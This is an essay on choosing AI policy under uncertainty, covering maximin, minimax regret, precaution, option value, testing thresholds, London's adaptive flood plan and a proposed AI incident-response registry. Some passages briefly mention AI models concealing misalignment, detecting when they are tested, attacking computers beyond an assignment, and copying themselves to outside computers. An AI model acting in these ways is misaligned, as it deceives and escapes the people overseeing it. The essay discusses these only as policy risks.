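Governments have to decide how to treat advanced AI even though nobody can say how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Decision theorists have worked out several rules for choosing without reliable probabilities. Each sounds sensible, but they can lead to different choices in the same situation.

### One choice under four rules

Suppose a government can let companies develop AI at full speed, make them develop it in stages with safety checks, or halt development. It doesn't know whether advanced AI is safe, manageable with care, or dangerous whatever precautions people take. The table gives each result a score invented for illustration, with 0 for an existential catastrophe.

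| Option | AI is safe | Dangerous but manageable with care | Dangerous whatever is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Staged | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Halt | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Staged development loses a little if AI is safe, because the benefits arrive later. Its score of 10 represents a world that survives badly damaged because people discover the danger late. A halt scores 30 in every case because people keep today's technology but go without whatever AI would have added.

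Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst scores are 0 for full speed, 10 for staged development and 30 for a halt, so the maximin choice is a halt.

Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. If AI turns out to be safe, halting falls 70 points short. If AI turns out to be manageable with care, full speed also falls 70 points short. Staged development never falls more than 20 points short, so it is the minimax regret choice.

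A robust option gives acceptable results under a wide range of assumptions, though it may not be the best option under any of them. If the minimum acceptable score is 50 points, staged development is acceptable in two of the three states, full speed in one and a halt in none.

Calculating expected value requires probabilities. If the chances of the three states are 80, 10 and 10 per cent, full speed is worth 80 points, staged development 72 and a halt 30. If they are 10, 10 and 80 per cent, the values are 10, 23 and 30, so a halt is best. Staged development has the highest expected value across much of the range between these cases, including when the three states are equally likely.

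These answers also depend on the scores. If safe AI at full speed were worth 1,000 points, staged development could fall 920 points short, and full speed would be the minimax-regret choice. If 25 points were acceptable, a halt would be acceptable in every state and become the robust choice.

The choice also depends on how the states are listed. Suppose we add a fourth state, in which a natural disaster is coming that only rapid AI development could prevent, and full speed scores 60, staged development 20 and a halt 0. The worst score for a halt is now 0, so the maximin choice switches from a halt to staged development. Full speed and staged development each reach 50 points in two states. If someone then lists the disaster as two states, a pandemic and an asteroid, full speed wins by three to two, although nobody has learned anything new.

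### Expected value when the stakes are enormous

Expected value takes every outcome into account, but a tiny chance of an enormous loss can decide the result. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that AI is dangerous whatever is done, and it is otherwise safe. Full speed then has an expected value of almost 100 points, compared with about 80 for staged development. But if we score a catastrophe under full speed at minus one million, to count all the people who would never be born, the expected value of full speed falls to about zero and staged development becomes the better choice. If the chance were one in 100,000, full speed would be better again, and we cannot distinguish those two probabilities using any evidence about AI.

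In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise an argument of Bostrom's that takes this much further. Bostrom assumed a 1 per cent chance that 10^54 people could exist in the future, and concluded that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. But the inputs, as Cremer and Kemp give them, multiply to 10^32 lives, a trillion times more than he concluded. The advice would be the same with either figure, so it hardly depends on the numbers.

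Philosophers illustrate the problem with a story called Pascal's mugging. A stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for your wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that anyone who strictly maximizes expected value would pay.

People worried about AI usually reply that its risk is nowhere near that small. Cremer and Kemp answer that this doesn't settle what to do about more speculative dangers, and suggest ignoring risks that fail a test of plausibility. A cut-off would let you keep your wallet, but it ignores how small risks add up. A thousand separate dangers, each with a one in a million chance, would all fall below a cut-off of one in 100,000, though together they amount to about one in 1,000.

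Bostrom proposed, as a rule of thumb, maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. People using this rule don't have to estimate how good the future might be, but they must still judge which option makes catastrophe less likely.

In the table, Bostrom's rule excludes full speed but doesn't settle the choice between staged development and a halt, because neither ever scores 0. It gives no weight to the 50 points lost by halting if AI is safe. The result also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom's definition includes a permanent failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology. By that definition, a permanent halt would be a catastrophe in every column. Anyone content with a long future at today's level of technology has good reason to reject that definition.

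### Precautionary principles

Under the precautionary principle, serious possible harm justifies protective action before the harm is proven. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) separates a weak version from a strong one. The weak version holds that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to take precautions. The strong version holds that if we cannot rule out serious harm, we must take serious measures to prevent it.

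The weak version is hard to dispute. It is an answer to a company that refuses to act until someone proves its product dangerous, but it doesn't specify which precautions a government should require or how much to spend on them.

The strong version is more definite, but its requirements can conflict. The legal scholar Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) calls it "literally paralyzing", because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* gives the example of arsenic in American drinking water, where low levels might kill more than 100 people a year in the worst case. But a stricter limit would make tap water more expensive, so some households might switch to untested wells. With AI, the strong version would forbid both building a system that might kill everyone and imposing a ban that might leave a deadly disease uncured.

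One reply is that precaution doesn't apply to every harm someone can imagine. The philosopher Hopster observes that scholars on all sides of the debate require a threat to be a realistic possibility. This requirement rules out the wizard example, but it is less useful for AI, because LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether a takeover by machines is realistic.

The philosopher Gardiner (2004) narrows the principle further, applying it only under the conditions John Rawls set for maximin: people lack reliable probabilities, they care little about the gains they would give up, and some of the possible outcomes are unacceptable. Gardiner argues that climate change plausibly meets all three. Stabilising emissions would cost an estimated 2 per cent of world production, and the economist Thomas Schelling calculated that a loss of that size would delay a doubling of American incomes from 2060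 to 2062.

AI fits these conditions less well. The probabilities are unreliable and some outcomes are unacceptable, but many people care a great deal about the gains, especially those with illnesses AI might help cure. Gardiner's conditions therefore don't support a general halt. They fit some smaller decisions much better. For example, OpenAI had little to gain from leaving its existing monitors off when it tested its agents' hacking ability in July 2026.

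*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's principle doesn't capture what people mean by precaution, and that a handful of practices from navigation do this better. That may be true of ordinary usage, but a government can still adopt Gardiner's conditions because they are sensible.

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, accepts precaution against catastrophes for two practical reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters, even when its probability is low. Politicians also delay when voters would pay for protection now and others would benefit much later. Sunstein adds that cases in which nobody knows the probabilities need separate treatment from ordinary risks.

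But Sunstein (2020) does not recommend maximin as a general policy. In *Maximin*, he calls it "a terrible idea" for most regulation because it is likely to make people worse off. In the table, choosing the halt over staged development gains 20 points in the worst state and loses 50 or 40 in the others. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* discusses decisions with unknown probabilities and mentions AI as a possible case. It adds that removing the worst case may eliminate a potential "miracle" or create new risks that are just as uncertain.

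### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on worst cases. Someone may not know the probabilities and decide to assume unfavourable ones, or may know them and still care more about avoiding a bad result than about getting a good one.

Buchak develops the second idea into an alternative to maximin. Her rule starts with an option's worst score and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. In ordinary expected value, the weight is the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person can use something smaller, such as the square of that chance. At odds of 80, 10 and 10 per cent, staged development is then worth

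$$10 + 0.9^2 \times 60 + 0.8^2 \times 10 = 65.$$

Full speed is worth 0.8² × 100 = 64 under this rule, slightly less than staged development, even though full speed has the higher expected value. Unlike maximin, the rule still lets large gains outweigh a small risk.

Buchak accepts that reasonable people differ in how much risk they will take for themselves. But she argues that when we choose for others whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should give worse outcomes as much weight as any reasonable person would. Climate policy should therefore be very cautious, because it affects future people, whom we can't ask. Caution also matters more for a gamble that people take only once, because good and bad luck can't average out. Both points apply to existential risk from AI.

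Her rule still needs probabilities, so it doesn't solve the problem of unreliable ones. Caution on behalf of strangers also has a downside for people alive now. A patient with a fatal disease might reasonably want faster AI development at odds that a healthy person would refuse.

### Options that are good enough in most futures

*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends robust satisficing, which means deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. Engineers have long done something similar. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2023) lists more than 110 strategies used in different fields to deal with uncertainty. Many of them, such as putting several layers of defence around a system, don't require a precise forecast of what will go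 wrong.

Lempert's group at RAND turned the idea into a method for planning with computers. Analysts simulate a policy in many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a study from 2000 that compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, and both together. The study used 1,611 combinations of assumptions about the economy and the climate. Taxes and subsidies together could beat taxes alone if, for example, energy users differed in their preferences and could learn about a new technology by adopting it. The analysts also mapped which policy was better under different probabilities, so they didn't have to agree on one set.

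The most serious objection is that saying an option succeeds in "most" futures requires counting them, and counting each future once works much like calling them equally likely. That is why splitting one disaster into two changed the result earlier. Mogensen and Thorstad think this objection is hard to avoid when analysts count futures.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial answer for analysts who count sets of probabilities instead. An analyst might check whether a policy has an acceptable expected value with probabilities of 80/10/10, 10/10/80, and many others. If the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, no set in that range is the true one, so counting the sets does not involve a hidden assumption about which one is true. They are unsure how persuasive people will find this answer.

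A robust choice also depends on what counts as good enough. RAND's researchers usually define "good enough" as having a small regret, so an option's rating depends on the other options available. Suppose we add a reckless option to the first table that scores 160 if AI is safe and −50, a future worse than extinction, if it isn't. The largest regrets become 70 for full speed, 80 for staged development, 130 for a halt and 120 for the reckless option. The choice under minimax regret changes from staged development to full speed, even though the reckless option isn't worth taking.

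Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which a hopeless candidate changes who wins. They prefer a fixed standard, which extra options cannot shift, and think it also suits catastrophes better. Global warming that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if it had become unavoidable and nobody could regret passing up a better choice.

A fixed standard can hide important differences, though. With a standard of 50, a halt that scores 30 in the worst state fails just as full speed does, even though full speed ends in an existential catastrophe. A government could deal with this by using two standards, first rejecting any option that risks a score of 0, which removes full speed, and then choosing the remaining option that reaches 50 most often. In the first table, this selects staged development. But the order of the standards is a moral choice, and it would have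 the government give up any benefit, however large, to avoid any realistic chance of catastrophe.

As Mogensen and Thorstad note, robust satisficing is also too recent for anyone to have observed the long-term results of policies chosen with it.

### Effects nobody can foresee

Even a careful simulation covers only the futures that somebody thought to include. In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Hilary Greaves examined what people should do when they are clueless about the distant effects of their actions. For example, helping a stranger across the road might change which people are born centuries later. But we have no reason to expect that effect to be good rather than bad, so it seems fair to ignore it.

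She found it much harder to deal with actions that have specific reasons for and against them and no clear way to weigh those reasons. For example, strict rules for American AI companies might give researchers time to make AI safe, but they might also let a less careful country take the lead. If the effects of that change lasted for centuries, they could be far larger than the immediate ones. A precise expected value would then be mostly guesswork, and it would be hard to find a clearly robust option.

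This cluelessness doesn't favour doing nothing, because doing nothing also has distant effects. The claim that AI safety matters because 10^54 people might one day exist depends heavily on what happens over millions of years, so cluelessness weakens it more than it weakens the claim that killing eight billion living people would be terrible.

### When the response is the danger

The score of 30 for a halt is based on the assumption that halting does no harm in itself. Cremer and Kemp argue that a response to existential risk can be catastrophic too. Their main example is a 2019 paper by Bostrom about inventions that might let small groups devastate civilisation. He considered having everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while officials watched for dangerous behaviour and could send police. Cremer and Kemp fear that such a system would lead to entrenched authoritarian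 rule. If enforcing a halt on AI created a permanent world dictatorship in even one of the three states, the halt's worst score would be 0, and maximin would pick staged development.

Cremer and Kemp support this fear with history. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's security powers, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The threat of nuclear war led the country to give the president sole power to order a nuclear attack. They also cite a study which found that natural disasters killed more people where governments had more emergency powers and used them, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. That finding is weaker evidence, because badly run governments might both rely on emergency powers and handle disasters poorly.

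Bostrom's defenders can reply that he was describing what might be necessary if a cheap and devastating technology appeared, not calling for surveillance now. Cremer and Kemp point out that his paper listed worldwide real-time surveillance under its policy implications, and an aspiring dictator could easily drop the conditions. Both points are fair. The threat to freedom also depends on what a government has to watch. Monitoring a few very large data centres would be much less of a threat than monitoring everybody, but it would work only while dangerous AI needed data centres that large.

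Cremer and Kemp would rather stop dangerous technologies than police everyone who might use them. They cite the 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed further research. This shows that countries can give up a technology, but weather weapons had never been very useful, and AI already earns companies billions of dollars. A ban on advanced AI would therefore be harder to enforce, and enforcing it might require some of the powers that Cremer and Kemp oppose.

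Cremer and Kemp also object to a small group of researchers and wealthy donors setting the rule for everyone. Bostrom's calculation assumes that adding happy people to the future is enormously valuable. Yet in one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge actions by their results. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to debate proposals to reduce existential risk, and ordinary people to approve them. They argue that diverse groups make better decisions and that voters would reject extreme sacrifices. They expect some to object that scholars only offer ideas, and reply that these ideas have already reached a British prime minister and a report by the UN Secretary-General.

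Public debate seems most useful for the value judgments in the decision. Experts know more than most citizens about whether AI might escape control, but they have no special authority to decide whether a score of 50 is good enough or how much present benefit to give up for future safety. But voters can be short-sighted, and democracies have built thousands of nuclear weapons. Even a well-run national assembly would leave out people not yet born and everyone in other countries whom its decision might kill.

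## Testing, waiting and plans that change with the evidence

The rules above are written as if a government decides about a technology only once. Often a government can wait, run a test, or start on a small scale and change course later. These options can make the true probabilities matter less, though they don't reveal them.

### What waiting is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can itself be a reason to restrict a project. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains why with the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. Clearing the forest is permanent, but if the government waits, it can still turn the forest into farmland later.

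Imagine that farming the land is worth 60 points in each of the next two decades. The standing forest is worth 20 in the first decade. In the second, it is equally likely to be worth 160, if scientists find a valuable medicine there, or only 20. These numbers are invented. The government has three options:

- Clearing the forest now is worth 60 + 60 = 120.
- Preserving it forever is worth 20 + 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 20 = 110.
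- Waiting ten years, then clearing it only if nobody has found the medicine, is worth 20 + 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 60 = 130.

A government should clear the forest if it has to commit today, but wait if it can. The 10 points gained by waiting are the option value of delay. The calculation uses ordinary expected value, so this gain doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

Delay has option value only if somebody learns something in the meantime. If the government would know no more about the forest in ten years, waiting would only lose it ten years of farming. Arrow and Fisher's result covers all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to clear the whole forest. Economists have disagreed about how widely it applies when a government can clear any amount. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that it still holds in most cases that matter, though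 Fisher was defending his own idea.

Few studies have measured how large option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered less than ordinary disagreements about what forests are worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of giving up a year's learning was more than three quarters of what they would pay for the clean-up.

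Extinction is irreversible, which seems to be a strong reason to delay advanced AI, but the value of a delay also depends on what people learn during it. Scientists can study a forest without cutting it down, whereas much of what people know about AI comes from building it. A pause would have some option value if researchers used it to study existing systems and improve their tests, but very little if nobody did this work.

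Delay can also do permanent harm. A patient who dies while a government waits for better evidence will not benefit from a later cure. The OECD makes a similar point about climate change, where governments may not recover the money they spend on controlling emissions, but also cannot reverse the warming that builds up while they wait. Other dangers continue during a delay too. Nobody knows the real figures, but as an invented example, if these dangers carried a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year and advanced AI could halve it, a ten-year delay would add about half a percentage point of risk. The delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than that to be worthwhile.

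If a careful company stops for two years and a careless rival continues, the rival may build the dangerous system first. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that waiting sometimes means missing the period when an action would have worked. Waiting can be better than acting now only if the later decision will be better informed or the action will do more good by then.

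### The Collingridge dilemma

A government that waits for evidence about a technology may get it too late to use it. The British historian of science David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it, but they don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know the effects, change is slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. Changing how people designed and used cars would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Today the pollution is easy to measure, but cars are hard to change because so much else depends on them.

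*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two options: keeping regulation flexible, or trying to predict a technology's effects earlier. Collingridge had little faith in prediction. He recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, but if it publishes the model's files, it cannot get the copies back. By Collingridge's standard, the company should keep a new model on its own computers at first, even if it intends to publish the files later.

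Decisions that are easy to correct usually cost more, as Collingridge acknowledged. Croy objects that nobody can judge whether the extra cost is worth paying without some ability to predict the mistakes. If nobody could foresee air pollution in 1908, nobody could foresee the cost of monitoring it either. The mistakes might also be trivial, and a slower, more flexible approach could delay something urgent, such as a treatment for AIDS. Croy concludes that developers should include some easily corrected designs among those they try, rather than insist on them everywhere. That is sensible for most technologies but less persuasive for AI, because people have already described a possible mistake that would be far from trivial, even if they disagree about its probability.

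Experience since 1980 is also more encouraging than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an American law review article, points out that a new technology often causes harm in familiar ways. A new kind of engine, for example, emits known gases that regulators can measure from the start. Even nuclear power, Collingridge's leading example, has killed far fewer people than many expected. The article cites a projection of about 4,000 early deaths from radiation after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal power in 2010 alone.

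The article attributes nuclear power's record to layers of safety equipment, a small number of sites with expert operators, and wide agreement that strict controls were necessary. Advanced AI shares some of these advantages, because only a few companies can train the strongest models. But they agree much less about controls. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also lists AI among the technologies whose vague boundaries make them hard to regulate. The term "AI" covers so many activities that a rule can easily restrict harmless ones and miss dangerous ones.

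Scientists have also paused research to examine its risks. In the 1970s, biologists stopped some early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under stricter laboratory rules. The catastrophe some had feared did not happen, perhaps because the scientists assessed the risk well, or perhaps only because they were lucky. Either way, research can continue more safely after a pause. However, public bodies paid for much of that research and could influence it by withholding their money. They have less of this influence over AI companies with private investors.

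### A test that people with different fears could accept

Testing is often a compromise between waiting and going ahead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has a technology worth 10 points if it is safe and −200 if it is dangerous. The chance that it is dangerous is p. The company loses 1 point by running a test, which catches 80 per cent of dangers and raises no false alarms. If the test finds a danger, the company abandons the technology and loses only that 1 point.

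The expected value of releasing the technology now is

$$10(1-p) - 200p = 10 - 210p.$$

With the test, only a fifth of dangers get through, so the expected value is

$$10(1-p) - 0.2 \times 200p - 1 = 9 - 50p.$$

Never releasing it is worth 0. The table compares the options.

| Chance of danger | Release now | Test first | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 9.6 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 1% | 7.9 | 8.5 | 0 |
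| 5% | −0.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 15% | −21.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 30% | −53 | −6 | 0 |

Testing first is the best choice if the chance of danger is between about 0.6 and 18 per cent. Two people could therefore give estimates of that chance that differ almost thirtyfold and still agree to test first.

How far they can disagree depends on the quality of the test. If it catches only half of dangers, the value of testing falls to 9 − 110p, and testing is the best choice only when p is between 1 and about 8 per cent. False alarms also affect this range. A test that catches 80 per cent of dangers but rejects a fifth of safe technologies is the best choice when p is between about 2 and 15 per cent. For the most advanced AI, nobody knows how many dangers a test would catch, partly because some models can detect when they are being tested.

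Expected value also hides how the risk accumulates when companies release many technologies. At a 5 per cent chance of danger, the test lets through one dangerous technology in every hundred it examines. If it examines 50 technologies, the chance that at least one dangerous one gets through is about 40 per cent. A company can usually recover from a faulty product and improve its test for the next one, but no one could do that after extinction.

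Raising the stakes changes the result even more. If we raise the loss from 200 points to two million, to represent the death of everyone, testing first is best only when the chance of danger is between about one in 1.6 million and one in 44,000. Someone who thought the chance of danger was 1 per cent would refuse to release the technology unless the test missed fewer than about one danger in 2,200. So an imperfect test can settle many arguments about ordinary harm, but it would not satisfy people who think extinction is reasonably likely. They could accept a small trial next, but only if any failure would stay small.

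The example also assumes that abandoning a dangerous technology keeps the world safe. If there is an even chance that a rival releases the same thing anyway, the test prevents only half as much harm. Testing is then better than immediate release only if the risk is above about 1.25 per cent. Never releasing would also no longer be worth 0, because the rival's release could still harm the company. A test is therefore most useful when every company that can build the technology has to pass it.

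### Finding where a plan fails

Real plans have many more parts than this example, and people disagree about all of them. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes two ways that planning around a single forecast can go wrong. The people involved may never agree on a forecast and so do nothing, or they may agree on one that turns out to be false.

In robust decision making, RAND's method, analysts start with a plan and simulate it in many possible futures. Once they know where it fails, they repair it and test it again.

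For example, a government might propose that independent testers examine every new AI model for three months before its release. Analysts could simulate this plan, varying how quickly models improve, how many dangers the tests catch and whether foreign companies obey. They might find that most failures happen when a company uses its new model for its own research during those three months. The government could then add a shorter check before internal use. The analysts would run the simulations again and might find that the testers had too few staff to do both checks. They would continue until the only failures left were ones that the government would accept or that no available plan could prevent.

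This method is good at exposing weak points that people can recognise once they see them. It is less reliable for measuring how safe the repaired plan is. Engineers can simulate a flood using equations they have checked against real rivers, but nobody has equally good equations for how companies and governments would behave as AI overtook them.

### How London plans for a rising river

In an adaptive plan, planners choose which measurements to watch, called signposts, and which readings will lead them to take the next policy step, called triggers. They prepare several possible steps in advance, which together form an adaptive pathway.

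London's flood defences are one of the best-developed examples. They protect 1.42 million people, but how high they need to be depends on how fast the sea rises. The Environment Agency, the public body responsible for the flood defence plan, published the first version in 2012. Its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) lists ten signposts, including sea level, the condition of the flood walls and how often the Thames Barrier closes. The barrier is a set of movable gates that keeps storm tides out of central London.

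Closing the gates too often would leave engineers too little time to maintain them, so the agency set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. If projections show that closures will reach this limit sooner than expected, the agency can raise the walls upstream earlier than planned, so that the barrier can stay open during more high tides. The wall heights for each stage of the work stay fixed, and only the dates change. If the projections rise sharply, the agency can also switch to a different pathway.

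Staff check the signposts every five years and update the plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. They found that the local sea level had risen by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990. According to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the updated plan moved the deadline for raising the upstream defences from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for deciding what to do about the barrier from 2050 to 2040. Deciding by 2040 leaves 30 years to have the new system working by 2070.

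The agency also kept all its options for the barrier open. It had originally favoured upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, further downstream. A new review found that the options had become much closer in their costs and benefits, so the agency will also keep considering flood storage and another site. Keeping these options open has value because the agency can wait for better evidence while the existing barrier still protects the city.

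The agency changed its plan without waiting for a disaster, but may not have changed it enough. 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений*, relaying a Financial Times report in August 2026, includes a warning that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The barrier has closed more often than planners assumed, and closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. If the warning is right, a decision made in 2040 would leave only 10 to 20 years to build a replacement.

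Even a good plan needs other people to follow it. The Environment Agency owns only 12 per cent of the estuary's flood defences, so it relies on other owners to raise their walls on time.

### Why this would be harder for AI

Five-yearly checks suit the Thames plan because the sea rises slowly. At 3.6 millimetres a year, it rises by less than two centimetres between checks. If the length of task that AI can handle kept doubling every four months, it would double 15 times in five years, growing about 33,000-fold. An adaptive plan for AI would need checks every few weeks or months and officials with the power to act on them just as quickly, though even that might be too slow during an intelligence explosion.

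Sea level is also easy to measure, but a misaligned AI system might conceal its misalignment and give no clear warning before it did serious damage. The best signposts may be smaller failures, such as a model attacking computers outside its assignment during a test. These could reveal some dangers early, but a long period without them would not prove that a system was safe.

Adaptive plans fit genetic selection better. A health service could track the health of children selected as embryos, and regulators could stop or change the practice if unexpected illnesses appeared. Because human generations are so far apart, regulators could often act in time to protect later children, though not those already born.

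A trigger can also fail because people ignore it. Mengesha explains that companies may resist precise triggers because promising to stop at a certain point takes away some of their freedom to negotiate or keep up with competitors. A company that stops also bears most of the burden, while everyone shares the benefit. Each false alarm makes the promise harder to keep by adding to the pressure for a looser standard. Without steady funding, regular monitoring can become occasional checks that give no useful warning.

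People may also fail to understand a warning they have received, as happened at OpenAI before the July 2026 break-in. Barrett and colleagues worry that AI companies make decisions under growing time pressure and increasingly use AI to write safety documents. A well-written document then no longer shows that anyone at the company understands the system. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the safety argument, predict its consequences, challenge it and revise it. They found the approach workable on paper in two scenarios but have not yet tested it with real decision-makers.

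A government could reduce these problems by barring companies from selling a model until it passes a test. A company would then gain nothing by delaying the test or leaving the results unread, whereas it benefits from delay if it can sell the model until someone proves it dangerous. The stricter rule is more of a burden when the model is safe, so it makes most sense for the few systems that could do the greatest harm.

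### Agreeing on the response in advance

Some AI companies have adopted thresholds that require stronger safeguards, but Mengesha argues that these policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how everyone would respond if prevention failed. Mengesha describes a "coordination gap", in which a company might know how it would respond to its own warning but not what its competitors, computing suppliers or the government would do.

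One of Mengesha's scenarios is an AI model that copies itself to outside computers but fails to make itself smarter. It's unclear how dangerous that would be, or who should respond. The developer knows the most about the model, a cloud provider may control the computers running it, and only a government can order other companies to help. They would lose time if they didn't discuss their roles until after the model had escaped.

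Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to prepare for such cases. An independent panel would choose the scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and organise exercises. Companies could also put up money they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

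Similar arrangements exist for other dangers. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators share a standard scale for describing accidents. But countries have had decades to develop those systems, and often still lack the capacity to follow the health rules. AI incidents are also harder to classify than a disease outbreak or a reactor failure.

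The registry is an untested proposal. Mengesha accepts that the panel might choose the wrong scenarios and that organisations might file impressive plans they could not carry out. Rivals and hostile governments might refuse to reveal their plans. Mengesha therefore suggests starting with willing companies or pairs of friendly countries, and restricting access to sensitive details. That seems realistic, and even a small group could discover that two of its members were each relying on the other to act. But such a group would leave out the actors least willing to cooperate, who may be the most likely to cause the emergency. The financial penalty would also have to be large, because a company that expected to earn billions from a new model would not shut it down to save a deposit of a few million.

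## Whether to make people smarter, and which technology should come first

Smarter people might design better tests for a dangerous technology and notice warnings sooner, but they might also build the technology faster. Researchers therefore disagree about whether cognitive enhancement would reduce existential risk, and whether it should come before or after advanced AI.

### Whether better morals should come before higher intelligence

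In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, the philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2011) defend an argument they first published in 2008. Their premises are that science gives small groups ever more power to destroy, that cognitive enhancement would speed science up, and that in a population of billions a few people will want to use that power. They conclude that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement, the use of drugs, genes or other biological methods to make people more altruistic and fair.

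Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose one in 10 million of the world's 8 billion people wishes for mass destruction, which makes 800 people. If one in 1,000 of those is able to cause it, the expected number who are both willing and able is

$$8\times10^{9} \times 10^{-7} \times 10^{-3} = 0.8.$$

If enhancement makes one in 100 able, the expected number rises to 8, even though nobody has become more malicious. Even a modest average gain could matter, because it greatly increases the share of people with very high scores. On the usual bell curve, raising everyone's IQ by 5.7 points would more than triple the share of people above 145.

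The calculation omits several things, most importantly that defenders would become more capable too. Suppose that without enhancement the expected number of able attackers is 0.8, and that police, laboratory security and vaccines stop nine in ten, leaving 0.08 expected successful attacks. If enhancement raises the number of able attackers to 8 but helps defenders stop 99 in 100, the expected number of successful attacks is still 0.08. The risk rises only if attackers gain more than defenders. Some attacks also depend more on materials, such as plutonium, than on intelligence.

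Persson and Savulescu think attackers have the advantage because causing harm is easier than doing good. Anyone with a car could kill several people on an ordinary drive, but few drivers get the chance to save as many. It took a worldwide campaign ten years to eradicate smallpox, whereas attackers could start a global epidemic much faster by releasing a modified virus at every major airport. Defenders also have to succeed every time, since stopping one doomsday plot does nothing to stop the next.

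These examples show that attackers have an advantage today, but not that more intelligence would increase it. Colonial settlers spread smallpox with infected blankets, while protecting people from it took medical research. If attacking is easy and defending is hard, defenders may gain more from being smarter. Attackers would probably gain more in the case of weapons that nobody can make yet, such as a virus that kills almost everyone it infects, because a few very able people could work out how to make them.

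The historical record is mixed. Persson and Savulescu cite the psychologist Steven Pinker, who estimated that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people instead of 100 million if they had been as deadly, relative to population, as the wars of a typical tribal society. Violence became rarer, but the same century produced nuclear weapons, which made the worst possible outbreak far worse. Average IQ scores also rose over much of the century, and nobody knows how much that contributed to either change.

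Raising intelligence would more clearly help against natural dangers such as asteroids and new diseases, because smarter people would improve the defences without making the dangers worse.

### Problems with moral enhancement

The argument requires a moral enhancement that could turn a would-be mass murderer into a decent person, and nobody has one. Carter and Gordon's *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* lists some candidates, including the hormone oxytocin, certain antidepressants and the heart drug propranolol, but none is known to have that effect.

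A treatment would also have to reach the people least willing to take it. *Too Clever for Our Own Good?* (Gibson, 2022) explains that this is why the 2008 paper proposed making safe and effective moral enhancement compulsory. Even a compulsory treatment might only cancel out the tenfold increase in ability. If it worked on 90 per cent of the 800 malicious people in the example, 80 would remain, and if one in 100 of those were able to act, the expected number of attackers would again be 0.8.

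Gibson suggests that voluntary treatment might work, because people learn how to behave from those around them. That is plausible for everyday selfishness, but less so for someone secretly planning mass murder.

Compulsion would also create another danger. A government that could change everyone's motives might make people obedient instead of good, which could lock in its own rule. The same problem affects the "God Machine", an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks the atrocious ones. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, argue that the machine would leave people with extensive freedom, and that protecting victims justifies the restrictions. But both claims depend on who decides which acts are atrocious. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher quoted in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* (Pavarini, McKeown and Singh, 2018), thinks moral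 enhancement would be too dangerous without educated citizens who respect one another's rights, and that a society with such citizens probably wouldn't need it.

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), John Harris objects that people need the freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu reply that morally enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do today, and would be no less free. This answers the objection well for a treatment that people choose to help them live up to their own values, but less well for one the state forces on them.

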